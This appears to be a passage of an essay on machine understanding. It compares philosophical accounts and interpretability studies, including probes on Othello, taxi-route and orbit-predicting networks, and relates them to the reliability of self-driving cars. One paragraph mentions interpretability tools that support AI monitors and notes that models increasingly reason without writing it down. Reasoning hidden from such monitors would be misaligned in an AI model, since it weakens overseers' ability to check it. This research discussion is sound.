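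Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reached a similar conclusion in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) by looking at how language models learn. They imagined two people, stranded on separate islands, who talk by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a stick or a bear is. They argue that meaning links words to something outside language, which a system trained only on words can never access.

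One objection to Bender and Koller's argument is that text contains a great deal of information about the world, and a model that has to predict descriptions of streets may do better by representing the streets. Current chatbots can also give advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller's supporters can reply that the web is full of advice about bears, so the question is no longer new to the model. That is fair, but it makes their prediction harder to test as the training text grows. Their argument also covers fewer systems than Searle's, because driving networks learn from cameras and lidar, and many LLMs now learn from images as well as text. Searle's argument still applies to these systems, since he thought a camera would only supply more symbols.

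### Judging by performance

People usually judge each other's understanding by asking questions. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes testing any agent, human or machine, the same way on a defined subject. The agent has to do well overall and almost never give a ridiculous answer, though it may make ordinary mistakes or admit that it doesn't know. Since nobody can ask every question, the tester asks a random sample and calculates how much confidence the result justifies. A good explanation also counts, because it is evidence about questions the tester didn't ask.

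The philosopher Ned Block objected to this kind of view in 1981 by imagining a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation. It would pass any test without understanding anything. But nobody could build it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of just 20 words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a real system has to compress what it learns.

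A model may do well on a test by using shortcuts. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which BERT, an early language model, had to choose which of two statements fitted an argument. It did nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to give away the answer, and when they removed these cues, BERT did no better than guessing. A defender of the performance view can reply that a better test exposed the shortcut without anyone looking inside the model. But somebody first had to suspect the shortcut, and researchers studying potemkin understanding argue that questions that are enough to test people may not be enough to test machines.

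### Structures inside the system

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that understanding something means grasping the connections within it, and that researchers can look for those connections inside a model. They distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first, a model connects different descriptions of one thing, such as a bridge. At the second, it connects things into facts, and at the third, it finds a principle behind many facts.

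Their clearest example of a principle comes from a small network trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means starting again from 0 after 112. So 55 + 71 gives 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers found that it had begun to treat each number *n* as an angle, θₙ = 2π*n*/113, and to combine angles with standard identities such as:

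cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

Because angles repeat after a full turn, the sum wraps round at 113 without a separate step. In this case, more training replaced a list of answers with a method that works for every sum.

A sceptic can object that finding a structure in a system doesn't show that the system grasps it. A climate model contains jet streams that a program could pick out, but no one says the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the structures they describe are stored in a simple form and that changing them changes the system's output in predictable ways.

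An LLM contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from sound methods to crude shortcuts, which operate side by side. For example, researchers found a mechanism that correctly handles an argument's logical form, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the content is can override it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd. A model's record of correct answers therefore doesn't show which mechanisms produced them.

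### Several kinds of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that people and machines may understand in different ways. Human understanding relies on compact models of cause and effect that need little data, while LLMs rely on correlations at a scale no person could handle. In their view, LLMs are better suited to problems that need huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to problems with strong causal mechanisms but little available knowledge.

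This account can seem to fit any result, because its proponents can count each success as a new kind of understanding and each failure as one of that kind's limits. They avoid this problem only if they say in advance which problems suit which kind. Mitchell and Krakauer did so in 2022, at least roughly, but recent results in mathematics fit their division poorly. AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades, in a subject that depends on strict reasoning and with no recorded solution to draw on. Mitchell and Krakauer could reply that mathematicians had recorded plenty of related work.

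### What each account predicts

None of these authors wrote a forecast for safety engineers, so the table shows what seems to follow from their arguments.

| Account | Where failures occur | Whether more training removes them | Whether a good record carries over to new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | No prediction | It might remove all of them | No prediction |
| Bender and Koller | Where the answer depends on the world and the training text doesn't supply it | More text won't remove them all, but training linked to the world might | Only where the text covers the new case |
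| Performance | Anywhere the tests didn't sample | Yes, if suitable tests show it | To cases from the range the tests sampled |
| Internal structure | Where a shortcut wins, or the model fails to use the right structure | Sometimes, depending on what the model learns | If the mechanism behind the record also works in the new case |
| Several kinds | Where a problem suits another kind of understanding | Mostly on problems that suit the system | To problems of a similar kind |

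On all of these accounts except Searle's, we should expect more failures in unfamiliar cases. If a car misreads an unusual queue, that doesn't favour one of them over another. They differ more on training and on whether it is worth inspecting a network's internal workings. Someone who judges by performance alone needs to do so only to save time or design better tests. On Beckmann and Queloz's view, two systems with identical records may deserve different levels of trust.

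*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that the most capable models give incompatible answers much less often than weaker ones. For example, a model might give an event a 60% chance and then refuse a bet on it at 2:1, although that bet would gain 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1, or 0.8 of the stake, on average. The finding counts against treating such inconsistencies as a permanent feature of machines, although a model can be consistent and still wrong.

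Any account of machine understanding also has to explain why systems that prove long-open theorems misread ordinary situations. General chatbots from leading companies, for example, have given a vomiting patient advice without asking about diabetes. They are a fairer comparison than the software that drove Waymo's cars past stopped school buses, which is not a theorem prover. Part of the explanation may be how people count success. A prover that is right once in 10,000 tries could still produce an important result, because a program can check each proof. The same success rate would be useless in a clinic, where a chatbot often gets only one attempt at its first reply and no program can check what the patient has left out.

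This is a problem for the view that understanding is a single quantity that a system has more or less of. It fits more easily with accounts that involve several kinds of understanding or a mixture of mechanisms, though partly because those accounts are so flexible.

### Probes and interventions

Looking inside a network means examining its internal activity, the long list of numbers it computes for each input. Suppose engineers want to know whether a driving network registers brake lights. They record its activity on thousands of images and fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activity alone whether the lights are on. A linear probe calculates:

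score = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the activity, *w* is a list of weights the probe learns, and *b* is an offset. A positive score means the lights are on. If the probe also works on new images, the activity contains this information in a simple form.

The network may still ignore it. It might register brake lights as a by-product of recognising car models and never use them to tell a queue from parked cars. To find out, the engineers have to alter the activity and watch the output. The smallest edit that reverses the probe's score is:

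*x*′ = *x* − 2 [(*w* · *x* + *b*) / ‖*w*‖²] *w*

Substituting *x*′ into the probe's formula gives −(*w* · *x* + *b*), so "on" becomes "off". The engineers then run the rest of the network. If its label changes from "queue" to "parked", the edited activity affects that decision. They also need to try edits of the same size in random directions, since a large enough disturbance could change any label. An unchanged label is harder to interpret, because the network may use another copy of the information that the probe didn't find.

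A robot-control model can register information without relying on it heavily. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that targeted changes of wording altered the model's internal computation. Yet such a model can recover much of its usual behaviour from vision alone, with no instruction.

The best-known positive result, which Beckmann and Queloz describe, concerns the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves without showing it a board or the rules. A fairly complex probe could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Another team later found that linear probes also worked if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When researchers altered the activity that represented a disc, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.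 The network was therefore using its record of the board, although it seemed to rely on that record less near the end of a game.

### The taxi model's map of Manhattan

A network can also give good answers and still seem to have a very inaccurate picture of its surroundings. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". The networks never saw a map. One set of routes contained shortest paths, another shortest paths with some random variation, and a third random wandering.

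Between 96% and 99% of each network's routes were possible, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. But checking one turn at a time is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A player who knows nothing about the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

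They therefore compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination. A network should accept the same continuations for both routes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The team then drew a map from the random-wandering network's directions, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Adding errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a much better map, so a few random errors couldn't explain the map's flaws.

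The team then forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Varied shortest paths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

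The shortest-path training routes averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of routes that long would include at least one detour (1 − 0.99³⁸), and 34% of the test routes failed. If the test routes were of similar length, a single detour was enough to make nearly every affected route fail. An almost perfect record on ordinary trips was a poor guide to performance when a road was closed.

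More training of the same kind did not help much. The network trained on varied shortest paths was far larger than the first and was trained on about ten times as many routes, but it was just as fragile. The random-wandering network was the same size as the second and was trained on about three times as many routes, but the wider variety of situations probably mattered more than the extra data.

#### A good map and a lost driver

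Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-wandering network and found an accurate map. They could read the taxi's position from this activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. To check that the network used this information, they edited the activity so that it represented the taxi at another intersection, one turn from its goal. In a sample of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct turn from the new position 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when they used the pattern for a random intersection instead, and never without an edit.

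The network's errors came from losing its place on the map. It stores over 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the network picks a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual location. Many of these errors have no visible effect because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so the chosen turn is often still legal. Similarly, if a self-driving car mistakes a queue of traffic for parked cars but turns off before reaching it, the error has no visible effect.

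Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the correct position signal after every move.

| Test | Unaided | With position strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Agreement between two routes to one place | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The change removed about two-thirds of the failures on long rides but only a quarter of those on detours. Losing track of its position clearly caused many of the network's errors, but either the network had other weaknesses or the correction was imperfect.

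The 2024 conclusion also still looks right for the networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13% and 17% of intersections in those, so the networks' maps do seem to be poor. For the random-wandering network, the behavioural tests correctly showed that it was fragile but pointed to the wrong cause. A developer who blamed the map might try to repair the network by adding more streets to the training data, while one who knew that it got lost far from its goal could train it on longer trips.

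### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts where planets will go has learned why they go there. The researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them.

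Its force predictions were poor. The team searched for a formula that fitted them and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities. The network had apparently learned separate rules of thumb that worked for orbits but didn't transfer.

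The experiment doesn't show that this type of network can't learn the law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the positions were encoded. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the predictions stable. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. Its activity almost perfectly encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse when it could use 100 positions, and the force when it could use only two.

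That second result is less surprising than it sounds. For short time steps, the next position is approximately:

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + (Δ*t*)² *a*(*t*)

Here *a* is the acceleration, which is force divided by mass. A network given only two positions can hardly predict a third without computing something equivalent to *a*. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and didn't alter the network's activity to test whether it used the force.

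Their comparison is still a useful warning against judging a model only by its track record. The network that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions, so a developer choosing by test score would have picked it. If another star passed close by, the planet would leave its ellipse, and a network that continued the curve would presumably predict the wrong path. Liu and colleagues suggest that a force-based model would work better in unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this.

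Current LLMs show a similar gap. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tested them on a simulated world with many interacting agents. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities but did worse than chance at inferring the agents' traits. Nearly all the models predicted the size of an intervention's effect less accurately than if they had assumed no effect. They also often got intermediate steps wrong even when their final answers were right.

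### What interpretability can't yet do

These studies worked because the researchers could score their probes against streets, board squares and forces they already knew. No complete list exists of what a street scene might contain or what a student might be thinking. A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for. Other tools search for meaningful patterns automatically, but Beckmann and Queloz note that these patterns may not hold up on new data.

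The largest research teams have lowered their ambitions accordingly. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to more practical problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change and now favours work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its tools for translating internal activity into text already support monitors in daily use, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. The need for such tools is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

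Findings about single neurons are more encouraging. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports findings by Goodfire that most neurons in the models the company studied have one main role. Whether this holds for the leading companies' own models is unclear, since their designs are secret. Even if engineers knew what each neuron responds to, they couldn't tell from that alone how a car will interpret a queue at a level crossing.

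### Reliability without settling the word

Safety engineers can do much of their work without deciding whether a machine understands. They define a failure, test the system in the conditions where it will operate, count the failures and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The sampling method in *Understanding Understanding* has the same form. People should accept the same bound whether or not they agree with Searle's argument.

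The difficulty is that a failure rate describes a system in a particular mix of conditions. If a share *q* of cases are rare ones, and the system fails at rate *f* in ordinary cases and *g* in rare ones, then:

overall rate = (1 − *q*)*f* + *qg*

The taxi network had the most trouble when it had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its goal. Such moments made up 0.1% of the total in ordinary use and 5.4% in the test with long rides. Suppose, for simplicity, that it failed at 10% of these moments and never at others. Without any change to the network, its overall failure rate would be 54 times as high on long rides (0.54%) as in ordinary use (0.01%).

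Engineers can deal with rare cases they know about by testing them separately and weighting the results. Doing this on public roads is slow. If a car meets a queue at a closed level crossing once in 10,000 trips, it would need about 30 million trips to get the 3,000 error-free encounters that would show a misreading rate below 1 in 1,000. A simulator or test track is much quicker, but it must reproduce whatever would mislead the car.

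Cases that nobody has thought of are harder, but statistics can help to estimate how often they will turn up. The mathematician I. J. Good published a method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If *n* recorded cases include *n*₁ types that appear exactly once, the chance that the next case is of a new type is about *n*₁/*n*. Suppose a company sorts 50,000 encounters with stationary traffic into types and finds 100 types that appear only once. About one encounter in 500 will then be of a new type, or 20 a day for a fleet with 10,000 such encounters daily. The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts the encounters, and it doesn't show what the cars will do in the new ones.

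To predict how a system will handle untested cases, an engineer needs a reason to think it will treat them like the tested ones. Past experience provides such a reason for people. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and then approves decades of driving, including in situations the test never covered. The record of how people drive after passing shows that this works tolerably well, and saying that a learner "understands" traffic is shorthand for that record. A newly trained network has no comparable record, and an update can change how it interprets scenes it used to handle correctly. Engineers who avoid the word "understands" still have to supply the evidence it stands for, either by showing which features the system relies on or by keeping it out of situations where a misinterpretation would be dangerous.
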